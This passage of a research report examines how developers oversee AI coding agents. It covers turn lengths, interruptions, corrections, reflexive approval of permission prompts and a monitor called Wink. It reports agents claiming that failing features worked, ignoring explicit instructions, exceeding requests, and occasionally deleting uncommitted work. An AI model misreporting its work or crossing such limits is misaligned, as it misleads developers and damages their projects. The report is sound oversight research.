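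At the top end, Jellyfish's 94 minutes is about twice Anthropic's figure. Jellyfish counts all the time until the next human input or the end of the session, including gaps in which the agent does nothing. In a small sample of its longest runs, it found one agent that had spent over three hours waiting for an automated build and test process to finish, and another that was running a scheduled check every ten minutes without producing anything. Under Anthropic's definition, an agent that stops after each check would presumably have a series of short turns instead of one long one. Jellyfish also hasn't separated sessions with a person at the keyboard from runs started by a script, which can keep an agent busy indefinitely.

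The 99.9th percentile depends on few turns, so it is noisy unless the dataset is enormous. SWE-chat has about 160,000 Claude Code turns, of which about 160 lie above the 99.9th percentile. That is four or five in an average week, and one developer with an unusual project could supply a whole week's worth, which helps explain why the weekly figure fluctuates. Anthropic has far more data, so the rise in its figure from 25 to 45 minutes is more likely to reflect a change in how people used the product, at least over those months.

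SWE-chat users sent about 13 prompts per session. At that rate, a user would have a one-in-a-thousand turn about once every 80 sessions, or about once a month for someone who opens a few sessions a day.

### Why the median turn is so short

In Codex threads from May 2026, the first turn was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve work that would take a person over an hour, by the same model's estimates. Johnston and colleagues take this to mean that users open with the broadest request and follow it with narrower refinements. Each refinement adds a short turn to the logs, so when tasks need many refinements, the median turn length mostly reflects those instead of the initial requests.

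Many turns also involve little or no work on the project. In the week before 11 June, only 60.3% of Codex turns used any external tool. The rest were presumably conversation, such as a question and a written answer. Zhu and colleagues found that the median request led to two tool calls, at least a quarter of requests led to none, and one in ten led to 30 or more.

The median turn length therefore gives a poor idea of where the agent's time goes. Suppose a developer's session has ten turns, nine of 40 seconds and one of 40 minutes. The median is 40 seconds, but the long turn accounts for 87% of the run time. Whether the developer was watching during that turn matters far more than what she did during the other six minutes. Zhu and colleagues' data are somewhat similar, with an average of 4.3 minutes per request even though the typical request involves only a couple of tool calls.

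People can use agents for many hours a week even if each turn is short. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a later Anthropic report that analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions up to April 2026.

### What turn length misses

A faster model shortens turns without anybody supervising it more closely. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Opus 4.6 that generates text 2.5 times as quickly. That would cut a 45-second turn spent entirely on generating text to 18 seconds, without changing the agent's work or freedom. Zed's figures show how much speed can matter. In the last week of March 2026, the median turn in its editor was in the low 30s of seconds for GPT-5.4 and 54.5 seconds for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet's 90th-percentile turn length had risen by 44% over the preceding three weeks. Zed couldn't tell whether the cause was overloaded servers, the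 way the model handled long contexts, or something else. An analyst with only the turn lengths might have concluded that Sonnet's users had come to trust it more.

The model can be idle for part of a long turn while it waits for a tool to finish or for a person to approve a command. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, tool calls that took more than a minute made up 4% of all calls but 85% of the time spent on tools. A slow set of tests can turn a three-minute job into a half-hour turn. Anthropic's list of what ends a turn doesn't include permission prompts, so time spent waiting for approval may also count as the agent's run time. If so, turns could get longer because people were slower to approve commands, or shorter because they had switched on auto-approve.

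Many coding agents can start subagents, which are other instances of the agent that each do part of a job. In SWE-chat, the agent delegated to at least one subagent in 48% of Claude Code sessions. If three subagents each work for four minutes at the same time, they add four minutes to the turn but do 12 minutes of work, so the turn's length understates the work. Counting the subagents wouldn't correct for this, because they don't always run at the same time. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) compares three coding agents on long tasks. When Codex used subagents, it typically started the first one 4% of the way through the run, but in many of those runs it never had two working at once.

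A similar problem arises when one person runs several agents. If five agents each take ten-minute turns, the person has to answer one of them every two minutes on average. The turn lengths make each agent look fairly independent, but the person is busier than someone running a single agent and has much less time to look at what each one is doing.

**Unattended runs.** The agents with the least supervision are mostly absent from these figures. Anthropic's data cover only interactive sessions, Johnston and colleagues leave out runs that are part of a script, and Baumann and colleagues remove data that seem to come from bots. Unattended runs are an established practice in some projects. *GHAgentCI* (2026) tracks code repositories that use coding agents in automated workflows, which start by themselves when somebody changes the code. An estimated 44% of these repositories drop the agents within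 a year, and the rest keep them longer.

Adding scripted runs to the statistics wouldn't be simple either. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), an experiment with scripted runs of Claude Code and Codex, had to drop turns as a measure for comparing the two because Codex recorded exactly one completed turn per session, however much work it had done.

These statistics pool everyone who used the product at the time, so they can change when the user base changes, even if no individual's habits do. Suppose one turn in a thousand lasts over 45 minutes, and the user base then doubles with newcomers who take as many turns as existing users but never one that long. Only one turn in two thousand now exceeds 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile falls. Conversely, the median could stay at 45 seconds while experienced users hand over longer and longer jobs, because new users bring small ones.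 Anthropic gives this as the reason it would expect a stable median in a fast-growing product, but says it can't measure the effects separately. Tracking the same users over time would help, but none of these turn-length figures come from such tracking.

### Why run time can't be divided by task time

The small session with the discount codes shows why the two numbers at the start of this report shouldn't be compared directly. Twelve hours is 960 times as long as 45 seconds, but that doesn't mean people let agents use only about a thousandth of what they are capable of.

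The agent's longest turn there was 90 seconds, which is 2.5% of the hour Ines would have needed to do the job by hand. The agent could hardly have been more independent on that task if it had done the whole job correctly from one message, without a question, a correction or an interruption. But if that single turn had taken 220 seconds, the total of its four actual turns, the figure would still have been only 6%. It can't get anywhere near 100% unless the agent becomes as slow as Ines. If next year's model did the job in 110 seconds, the figure would drop to 3%.

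*AgentTime* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on rebuilding existing programs, work that could take people hours or days, with no internet access and no human intervention. Opus 4.8 ran for 85 minutes on average and passed 65.1% of the tests, while GPT-5.5 ran for 17.5 minutes and passed 60.5%. If a person needed eight hours for one of these programs, the average run would take 18% of that time for Opus 4.8 and less than 4% for GPT-5.5, though both models had the same freedom and did about equally well. Opus 4.8's runs ranged from 10 to 177 minutes, so even for one model there is no fixed ratio between agent time and human time.

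Anthropic declines to make the conversion for the same reason. It mentions METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 mainly to explain to readers why its own figures are so much lower. (It does argue from other evidence that people give agents less freedom than they could handle, which is a separate claim.)

A fairer comparison would measure both tests and real use by how long the work would take a person, and the data on Codex request sizes come closest to that. In May 2026, about a quarter of the sampled individual users asked at least once for something that would take a person a full working day or more. A working day is the same order of magnitude as the 50% horizons METR was publishing for leading models that spring. So at least some people hand over work near the limit of what agents can do, even though the typical turn lasts less than a minute.

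The Codex figures are still only roughly comparable to METR's. METR times people who are new to the code, while gpt-5-mini estimates the time for "an experienced human", who might be much quicker. The Codex figures also count the tasks people requested, whether or not the agent completed them successfully.

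## How often people interrupt, correct and approve

People interrupt few turns. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, users with around 10 sessions behind them interrupt 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupt about 9%. Most turns shorter than the 45-second median therefore end some other way, probably often because a small request was done. Even if every interruption by experienced users fell in the shorter half of their turns, 82% of that half would still have ended without one.

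At a rate of 9%, a user would still interrupt about once in a session of 13 prompts, the average in SWE-chat. Baumann and colleagues found a lower rate in SWE-chat itself, where users interrupt 4.5% of Claude Code turns, even though early adopters of a new tool are probably closer to Anthropic's experienced group than to its newcomers. Some of the abandoned sessions missing from SWE-chat probably ended with an interruption, and its many quick git requests leave users little time to interrupt.

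Some interruptions come in Claude Code's plan mode, where the agent writes a plan and asks the user to approve it before it edits anything. The tool call that presents the plan makes up 0.1% of all tool calls in SWE-chat, but it is the last one in 14.7% of interrupted turns. By that count, users stopped roughly 1,050 of about 3,000 plans, or a little over a third. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a similar figure from the company's own data, with users rejecting 39% of plans. So perhaps one interruption in seven comes from a user who has read a plan and declined it, rather than one who saw the agent going wrong and stopped it.

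### Corrections after a turn

Developers supervise agents more through their next message than by interrupting them. In SWE-chat, users push back after 45.7% of prompts, about ten times as often as they interrupt. They do one or the other on 50.2% of prompts, which is the exact sum of the two shares because SWE-chat counts interruptions separately. The rate is about the same when the agent writes all the committed code as when the developer writes some of it, and it changed little between January and September 2026. It varies more by subject, reaching 74% for prompts about front-end work (the parts of a program that its users see).

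These figures depend on how a language model classified each prompt. Baumann and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, each prompt along with the whole conversation before it, and told it to choose between correction, rejection, failure report and no pushback. In doubtful cases, it was to lean towards pushback if the message contained words such as "undo", "broken" or "I said", and towards no pushback if the message read like a separate next step. One example of no pushback is "Change the button color to blue", but the same words would be a correction from someone who had already asked for blue, so the model needs the earlier conversation.

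To check the model's labels, two of the researchers independently classified 90 prompts. They agreed on 89% when using four categories and on 94% when deciding only whether a prompt was pushback. They then settled their disagreements and compared the model's labels with 100 agreed labels. The model matched 67 on the four categories and 79 on whether the prompt was pushback. GPT-5.4 matched 74 and 83, but would have cost far more to run on the whole dataset.

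So the model mislabels about one prompt in five on the simpler question, and the effect on the pushback rate depends on the direction of the errors. If the model mislabels the same share of pushback prompts as of other prompts, the true rate would be about 43%, close to the published figure. If all of its errors were false alarms, the true rate would be about 25%, and if all were misses, about 67%. The accuracy itself is also uncertain, between about 70% and 86%, because the sample was only 100. Pushback is far more common than interruption in all of these cases, but "half of all turns" is a rough estimate. The split between corrections, rejections and failure reports is even less reliable. Baumann and colleagues warn against taking the labels at face value.

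*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also gives reason for caution about counts made by a language model. The study searched 20,574 sessions, including the first release of SWE-chat, for breakdowns that became visible when a developer corrected or resisted the agent. GPT-5.4 extracted 29,896 candidate episodes, but kept only 53.9% of them in a second pass that checked whether the quoted evidence supported each claim. In some of the discarded episodes, the model had flagged as a problem something the developer never objected to. In others, the claim that the agent was at fault relied on files or tool results that weren't in the log. Two experts reviewed 200 of the surviving episodes and judged 93% of them genuine.

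That leaves 16,118 episodes, or about 0.8 per session, while SWE-chat's averages imply about six pushback messages per session. The two numbers measure different things, because an episode can run over several messages and Tang and colleagues required evidence that the agent had departed from what the developer asked for or meant. Many of the sessions they studied were also short. The 53.9% can't be used to scale down SWE-chat's rate, since the model and the instructions were different, but it shows that a language model searching transcripts for friction can report nearly twice as much as the evidence supports.

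Questions are also hard to classify. The instructions for SWE-chat treat "why did you use a list here?" as ordinary conversation, while those in *SWE-WhatIf* include a note that a question can be an objection. A developer who asks why the agent changed a file may be curious, or may be telling it to undo the change.

### Why auto-approval and interruptions rise together

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turn on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. The same experienced users also interrupt more, which may seem inconsistent with the trust that auto-approval suggests.

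Anthropic explains both as a shift among experienced users from approving each action to monitoring the agent. A newcomer who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, and so rarely needs to stop the agent partway through. With auto-approve on, there is no prompt, so the user has to watch the agent and interrupt it. On this reading, experienced users may also have learnt to recognise when the agent needs stopping.

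Suppose that people interrupt one fixed share of turns when they approve by hand and another with auto-approve on, and that experience only changes how often they use each setting. By a rough calculation that treats shares of sessions as shares of turns, going from 20% to 40% auto-approval would then raise interruptions from 5% to 9% only if people interrupted 21% of auto-approved turns and 1% of the others. A gap that wide seems unlikely, so experienced users probably interrupt more even under the same setting. Better judgement about when to step in could explain that, but so could several other things.

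Experienced users may interrupt more because they bring harder tasks. Anthropic mentions this possibility, and in its data people interrupt more when a session's goal is more complex. The interruption rate could therefore rise with experience even if people watch just as closely as before. The published curve pools all tasks, so it can't separate the effect of harder tasks from the effect of closer or looser supervision. Comparing new and experienced users on tasks of similar difficulty could help separate them.

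**Default settings.** Claude Code asked about each action by default at the time, so a newcomer who never opened the settings would count as preferring to approve by hand. Some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people finding the option rather than trusting the agent more. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode, which uses a classifier, unless the user has chosen another setting. If newcomers interrupted less because they approved actions by hand, people who joined after that date should interrupt more from the start.

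Anthropic's curves for auto-approval and interruption could both rise with experience even if nobody changed their habits, because the people who reached 750 sessions may never have resembled the average newcomer. The curves cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and were published on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged at least about five a day. These people may have auto-approved and interrupted often from their first week, while more cautious or casual users dropped out of the data before getting that far.

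Survey evidence makes this more plausible. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as planning, testing and documentation. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Some of the differences between developers could come from experience, so the survey doesn't rule out Anthropic's account. As with turn lengths, tracking the same people over time would be a better test.

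Among Anthropic's own staff, however, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The staff presumably became more experienced over those months, but the models and the product changed too. Interventions per session can also fall while interruptions per turn rise, if sessions contain fewer turns. The shift towards monitoring probably accounts for some of the rise in interruptions, but the published curves don't show how much.

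### Human involvement on simple and complex tasks

Anthropic reports a related pattern on its public API, which other companies use to build their own agents on Claude. It analysed individual tool calls on the API because it couldn't reliably link them into sessions. Claude estimated how complex the task behind each call was and whether a person was involved in some way. By these estimates, people were involved in 87% of calls on minimal-complexity tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on high-complexity tasks, such as writing a compiler.

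Both figures are upper bounds, and the true percentages are probably lower. When Anthropic checked Claude's labels by hand, the "no person involved" labels were nearly always right, but some of the labels that reported involvement were wrong. For example, a transcript can contain a person's words only because the agent is analysing or moderating them. The 20-point gap could be wider or narrower, depending on which kind of task has more of these errors.

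On complex tasks, people take part in a smaller share of tool calls in the API data but interrupt Claude Code more often. Both can be true because the first figure counts tool calls and the second counts turns. Someone who approves both commands in a two-command job takes part in every tool call without interrupting, while someone who lets 29 commands run and stops the thirtieth interrupts the turn but takes part in only one call out of 30. Anthropic gives two explanations for the smaller share. Approving every step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, and complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users. Anthropic can't check the second explanation because the API data don't show how long someone has been a user.

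### How often the agent asks

Agents also stop on their own to ask for clarification, and the two main sources disagree on whether they do this more often than people interrupt them. Anthropic finds that Claude Code does, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Baumann and colleagues find that Claude Code asks in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it writes, while users interrupt it in 3.5% to 5.2%. They describe the low share of questions as surprising, given Anthropic's result.

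Part of the disagreement may come from what counts as a question. The SWE-chat figure appears to rest on a tool called AskUserQuestion, with which the agent presents a set of options to choose from. An agent can also end its reply with an ordinary sentence such as "Should I update the tests as well?", and a count of tool calls would miss that. Anthropic had Claude analyse why the agent stopped, and the resulting list is broad:

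| Reason the agent stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% |

An agent could make many of these requests in plain text. Only 13% of the stops were about an unclear request, which is what "clarification" usually suggests.

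The mix of tasks could also matter. In SWE-chat, the agent asks a question in 6.8% of turns when the user wants code written, but in 2.7% when the user wants code explained or tested. If Anthropic's users ask for new code more often than the developers in SWE-chat, they would see more questions from the same agent. Product features may also contribute, and Anthropic says that plan mode might affect its figures. A change over time is a weaker explanation, because the share of questions in SWE-chat has been fairly stable since January 2026, when the two datasets overlap.

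None of these explanations has enough evidence to settle the matter. But the SWE-chat transcripts are public, so someone could count the plain-text questions in them and check whether the order reverses.

Anthropic interprets the more frequent questions on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but adds that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The rate includes both useful and unnecessary questions, so even if sources agreed on it, it wouldn't show whether agents ask too little.

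### How closely people read permission prompts

Claude Code users approve nearly every action the agent asks about. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's August 2026 post reported 97%. The drop in refusals from 7% to 3% could mean that users had become less attentive, that the agent proposed fewer bad commands, or that the prompts covered different actions.

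Anthropic suspects that many users approve by reflex, noting that they refuse 3% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. The contrast shows that users readily say no when they have something substantial to judge, but a plan also contains more to disagree with than a request to run the tests. If 97% of commands are harmless and wanted, a user who reads every one carefully will also approve 97%.

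A better test is whether people notice a planted bad command. A research vendor working for Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, so the danger was usually detectable.

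The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have clicked through prompts faster than developers who had something to lose. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to make auto mode the default. People at work may therefore be more careful than the low average suggests. The artificial setting is a weaker explanation for the decline over a session, since it was the same for early and late prompts, though paid testers may tire of a task sooner than people who care about the outcome.

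Independent evidence supports this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. When the agent overstepped its task, a person had usually explicitly approved the action. Salerno and colleagues also interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They concluded that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study of consent prompts, 3 of 16 participants said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away.

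Even an attentive user may not be able to tell from an approval prompt what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the user approved a prompt that didn't make the effects clear (some reports involved both). A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, for example, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Since these are all reports of problems, they can't show how often approval goes wrong.

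Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Some of these rules are very broad, such as one that permits any Python command and so lets the agent do almost anything a Python program can do. A session under such a rule may not count as auto-approved, so the figures of 20% and 40% probably understate how much agents do without asking.

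### Careful with code, quick with actions

The survey by Wu and colleagues, published in November 2026, asked the same developers how they review code and how they approve actions. The researchers recruited them in August and September, partly through social media and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and partly through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The questionnaire asked about the past month or the most recent typical month of work. It took about 20 to 30 minutes, and respondents could receive six dollars.

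The researchers received 583 submissions and kept 203. They first removed 122 for reasons such as failed attention checks, duplicates and incomplete answers. They then dropped 251 from the social media channel because the respondent had finished in under 13 minutes, and removed seven more after checking suspicious answers by hand. The time limit cut about two-thirds of the remaining responses from that channel, possibly including some honest but fast ones. It removed nobody from Prolific, and the main results pointed in the same direction in both groups. The final sample isn't representative of developers in general. About 64% of respondents lived in the United States, half used agents daily, and 79% named Claude Code among the agents they used most.

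In this group, 57% said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed. About half said they carefully review most or all of the code agents write. Yet 61% of these careful reviewers often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This six-point difference could easily be chance in a sample this size. The results are compatible with careful reviewers having anywhere from less than half to about 1.4 times the other developers' odds of often approving actions without close review.

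The 61% includes anyone who often approves at least one of the survey's seven types of action without close review, even a developer who checks every destructive command but often approves web requests without a close look. Across all respondents, the share who often approve without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. If habits for the seven types were unrelated, these shares would imply that at least 81% of people do so for one type or more. The actual figure for the whole sample was 64%, which suggests that the same people tend to approve several types without close review.

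Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier users could have both heard of more incidents and approved more actions.

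These habits are self-reported rather than observed, and quickly approving a familiar, low-risk action can be sensible. The survey had no question about rules that approve certain commands in advance, so two developers who gave the same answer may have seen very different prompts.

Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. This could still fit Anthropic's account if those developers watch the agent more closely while it works, a hypothesis that Wu and colleagues raise but leave for later studies to test.

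## Why people step in

The agent was making a mistake when Ines stopped it from rewriting the shop's database, but it also lacked a fact that only she knew. People also step in when the agent has done nothing wrong. Ines may not have known how she wanted the error message to look until she saw it on the checkout page, and another developer might stop the agent just to run the tests herself.

People step in for at least four reasons: the agent makes a mistake, it lacks context that only the person has, the person hasn't yet decided what she wants, or she prefers to do the next step herself. A more capable model should make fewer mistakes, but it wouldn't necessarily affect the other three. It is hard to measure how much each reason contributes, because developers rarely write down why they step in and may send a single message for several reasons.

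### Reasons for interrupting

Anthropic used Claude to work out why users stopped the agent in a sample of 500,000 Claude Code interruptions, then grouped similar reasons. The last column below gives the most likely cause for each group.

| Reason for interrupting | Share | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Agent error or missing context |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | Agent error or slow service |
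| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% | Preference for doing the next step |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing or committing | 7% | Preference for doing the next step |
| To change requirements mid-task | 5% | Undecided person |

These groups cover 68% of interruptions, and Anthropic notes that the list isn't exhaustive. The last three rows, 19% in total, don't involve a mistake by the agent, so mistakes could account for at most about four-fifths of interruptions. The true share may be far lower, because the largest group combines corrections with missing context and nearly a third of interruptions have no listed reason.

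The 5% figure for changed requirements probably understates how often people are undecided, because someone who finds out what she wants by looking at the result usually does so after the agent has stopped, when she can no longer interrupt it.

When surveyed, developers put more of the blame on the agent. Of the 203 developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 65% said they step in because the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, 54% because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked. Fewer said they step in because the agent is about to modify files it shouldn't touch (35%) or run a risky or destructive command (34%). Respondents could choose several reasons, and the percentages are shares of developers rather than of interventions, so a problem someone has once a month counts as much as one they have every day.

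"Misunderstood the task" also leaves open why the agent misunderstood. One respondent complained, "I end up spending more time explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions", which sounds at least partly due to missing context. Developers who step in over misunderstandings were more likely to want the agent to pause when instructions are ambiguous (66%, against 40% of the others), so some of them apparently recognise that their own instructions are part of the problem.

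### What agents get wrong

Tang and colleagues' study of 20,574 sessions gives the most detailed account of agents' mistakes. Developers who used SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories in a project's repository, produced 14,789 of the sessions, and the other 5,785 come from the first release of SWE-chat. The sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026. About 12,200 took place in code editors such as Cursor, and about 8,300 on the command line, mostly with Claude Code.

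The study includes only mistakes that a developer visibly objected to, so it shows which kinds of mistakes people object to, but not what share of all interventions are due to mistakes.

GPT-5.4 sorted the 16,118 episodes into categories that two of the researchers had developed. An episode could belong to more than one.

| What went wrong | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | Turned a minimal change to one database column into a full migration |
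| Agent misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | Built infinite scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages |
| Agent misreported its own work | 22.6% | Claimed that a feature worked when it still failed |
| Agent wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Caused compilation errors or broke existing features |
| Agent misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | Blamed the cache for a build failure in particular files |
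| Agent went beyond the request | 10.2% | Edited code in response to a question |
| Agent ran a malformed command | 2.9% | Used an incorrect path |

Developers most often complain that the agent ignored something they had explicitly told it, sometimes repeatedly. Faulty code ranks only fourth. Tests like METR's would mostly miss ignored instructions, because an agent can pass them even if it makes a much larger change than the developer wanted.

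Tang and colleagues also had the model assign causes to the episodes. It attributed 36.5% to a failure to follow instructions, 15.4% to an underspecified instruction, 11.1% to acting before looking at enough of the project, and 9.5% to expanding the scope. Losing earlier context (4.3%) and following a default habit against the developer's wishes (2.4%) were rarer. The model couldn't determine the cause in 26.9% of episodes. Excluding those, the developer's instruction was underspecified in about a fifth of episodes. Among episodes where the agent misread what the developer wanted, the share was 44%.

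These causes are less certain than the descriptions of what went wrong. The model matched the experts' agreed labels for 72% of causes, and the two experts had initially agreed on only 65%. The largest category is also a catch-all for cases where the agent had clearly received an instruction and didn't follow it, so it explains little about why the agent failed.

Each episode is defined by a developer's objection, so the developer noticed every one of these mistakes. In 90.7% of episodes the conversation doesn't show whether anyone solved the problem, probably because people report failures more often than they confirm successes. In 91.5% of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%. The 3.0% figure doesn't show that agents rarely catch their own mistakes,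 because bugs they fix before anyone complains usually aren't counted as episodes.

In 90.5% of episodes the only harm was wasted effort and lost trust, and in 8.4% the damage was easy to reverse. In eleven episodes, or 0.07%, it was hard to reverse. In most of these the agent had crossed an explicit limit, for instance by rewriting a project's history and deleting uncommitted work. Tang and colleagues warn against concluding that agents are inherently safe, because developers were catching the mistakes as they happened. Their severity ratings are also the least accurate part of the study and matched the experts' labels in 64% of cases.

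On the command line, 49.5% of episodes involved a broken instruction and 8.5% involved faulty code, compared with 32.3% and 22.9% in editors. The two groups used different agents for different work, so the difference may have little to do with the command line itself. Developers can fix small coding errors in an editor without telling the agent, but this would lower the editor figure for faulty code, so it doesn't explain why that figure is higher.

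### Requirements that emerge during the work

*Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study with the same lead author, suggests that much of what developers tell an agent isn't about mistakes. The study covered 74,998 messages from 11,579 chat sessions in Cursor and GitHub Copilot. GPT-5 mini labelled the purpose of each message, and a message could have several labels.

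Only 5.9% of messages asked for something new. Another 24.8% asked the assistant to adjust or refine existing code, 7.2% redirected it because its output ran but missed the developer's intention, and 24.0% reported a failure. Some redirections also count as adjustments, but even without them, about 22% of messages asked for an adjustment, three times as many as redirected the assistant. The researchers conclude that developers specify their tasks gradually instead of completely at the start. They found that developers iterated either because the assistant's output differed from what they meant or because the goal or the surrounding system changed. In one example, a developer had added a field on the server and asked the assistant to update the user interface to match.

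The low share of requests for something new is weaker evidence than it looks, because a developer who gives a complete specification and then sends nine small follow-ups would also make only one such request in ten messages. Most of the projects were also small and personal, and two-thirds of the repositories had a single contributor. People working alone on a new project may plan less than a team with written requirements. The 20,574-session study collected its SpecStory data in the same way, so the two studies overlap and don't independently confirm each other.

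*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) turns recorded sessions into test tasks. For 87.6% of the tasks, the researchers needed at least one message after the opening one to establish the requirements. They also examined 34 tasks that continued over several sessions, and found that 33 of the 40 later sessions substantively added or changed requirements. This proportion shouldn't be applied to ordinary tasks, because tasks that stretch over several sessions are probably those whose requirements changed most.

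A person who adds a requirement late may have been undecided, or she may have known it all along and either not bothered to write it down or assumed it was obvious. An agent can get the answer by asking only if she already knows it. Replaced requirements are better evidence of indecision than added ones, since a person who contradicts her earlier instruction has usually changed her mind. In the later sessions of those 34 tasks, 28% of the roles the researchers assigned involved modifying or replacing an earlier requirement, and 37% involved adding something new.

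### Nitpickers and mind changers

Few SWE-chat sessions show people changing their minds, which seems odd if people do so often. Baumann and colleagues sorted the users in their sessions into four types: "expert nitpickers", who have a stable goal and give precise corrections; "vague requesters", who leave most decisions to the agent; "mind changers", who change the goal partway through; and "other". Expert nitpickers are the most common, even in vibe coding sessions, where they account for 36.7%. Mind changers account for 4.6% of vibe coding sessions and 8.0% of the rest.

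The definitions explain much of the difference. A user counts as a mind changer only if they revise what the agent is building, like one user who first wanted to hide a command and then decided to remove it. Someone who keeps the same goal but discovers six details she wants done differently counts as a nitpicker. These results fit with the editor study if people usually know roughly what they want and work out the details as they go.

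The label "nitpicker" may also make these users sound fussier than they are. Baumann and colleagues told the labelling model to choose this type over "other" when a user makes specific technical demands, even if she rarely corrects the agent. So a developer who writes precise requests and accepts most of the results could count as a nitpicker. The model's labels matched 69 of 100 labels that the researchers had agreed on. A user's most common type matched her sessions only about three-quarters of the time, so the types describe sessions better than people.

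### When people would rather do it themselves

In Anthropic's table, 14% of interruptions came from people who had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Some of them probably wanted to be responsible for that step, like a developer who lets the agent write the code but wants to deploy it herself. The figure doesn't include people who never started the agent, or who waited for it to finish and then carried on alone.

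Wu and colleagues asked developers why they sometimes don't delegate at all. The most common reason, given by 59%, was that doing the task themselves would be faster or easier. Another 51% wanted to understand the problem deeply or practise a skill, and 38% expected that guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. The first and third reasons depend on how good the agent is, but a better agent wouldn't reduce the wish to understand or practise, and might strengthen it if developers worried about losing their skills.

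### A trial of automatic correction

Logs and surveys can show which factors go along with interventions, but an experiment can test whether removing some of the agent's mistakes makes people step in less. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan et al., 2026) reports such an experiment at Meta, on a coding agent that thousands of the company's developers use in their code editor.

They started by reading hundreds of runs that users had marked with a "dislike", and chose four common misbehaviours to correct: failing to follow instructions, making changes nobody requested, getting stuck in a loop, and repeatedly calling a tool incorrectly. A language model then found at least one of these in about 29% of nearly 43,000 ordinary runs. Failing to follow instructions was the most common, at 16%, followed by repeated incorrect tool calls, at 14%.

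Wink is a second program that reads the record of a run at regular intervals while the agent keeps working. When it detects one of the four misbehaviours, it adds advice, hidden from the developer, to the agent's conversation. In one case, a user had asked the agent to run a particular review tool in its thorough mode, but the agent started reading the code itself. Wink added advice to use the tool as requested, and the agent did.

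For 15 days, the researchers switched Wink on for only half of the live traffic. In that half, engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session, and the agent used 5.3% less text. The share of tool calls that failed was 5.07% with Wink and 5.29% without it, a relative reduction of 4.2%. Runs were also 4.3% shorter with Wink, but that difference could be due to chance.

At first sight, Wink's corrections seem to work well but barely reduce how often people intervene. The agent recovered 91% of the time in runs where Wink stepped in once, and 79% of the time where it stepped in repeatedly. If Wink fixes most misbehaviour and people still intervene nearly as often, most human interventions must have other causes.

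But the recovery rates have no comparison group. A language model judged whether the misbehaviour had stopped within the next 15 steps, and some agents would have stopped without advice. Nanda and colleagues report cases in which the agent had already recovered before the advice arrived. In a separate experiment that gives a fairer measure, Wink found misbehaviour in 18.6% of its checks when it only watched and in 15.1% when it also gave advice, so the advice reduced misbehaviour by a little under a fifth.

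Assuming that interventions caused by these misbehaviours fall in proportion to the misbehaviours, interventions should have fallen by about 19% if these misbehaviours caused all of them. They fell by 4.2%, which suggests that these misbehaviours cause a little under a quarter of interventions. But judging by the reported significance level, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%, which would put the share between about 5% and 40%.

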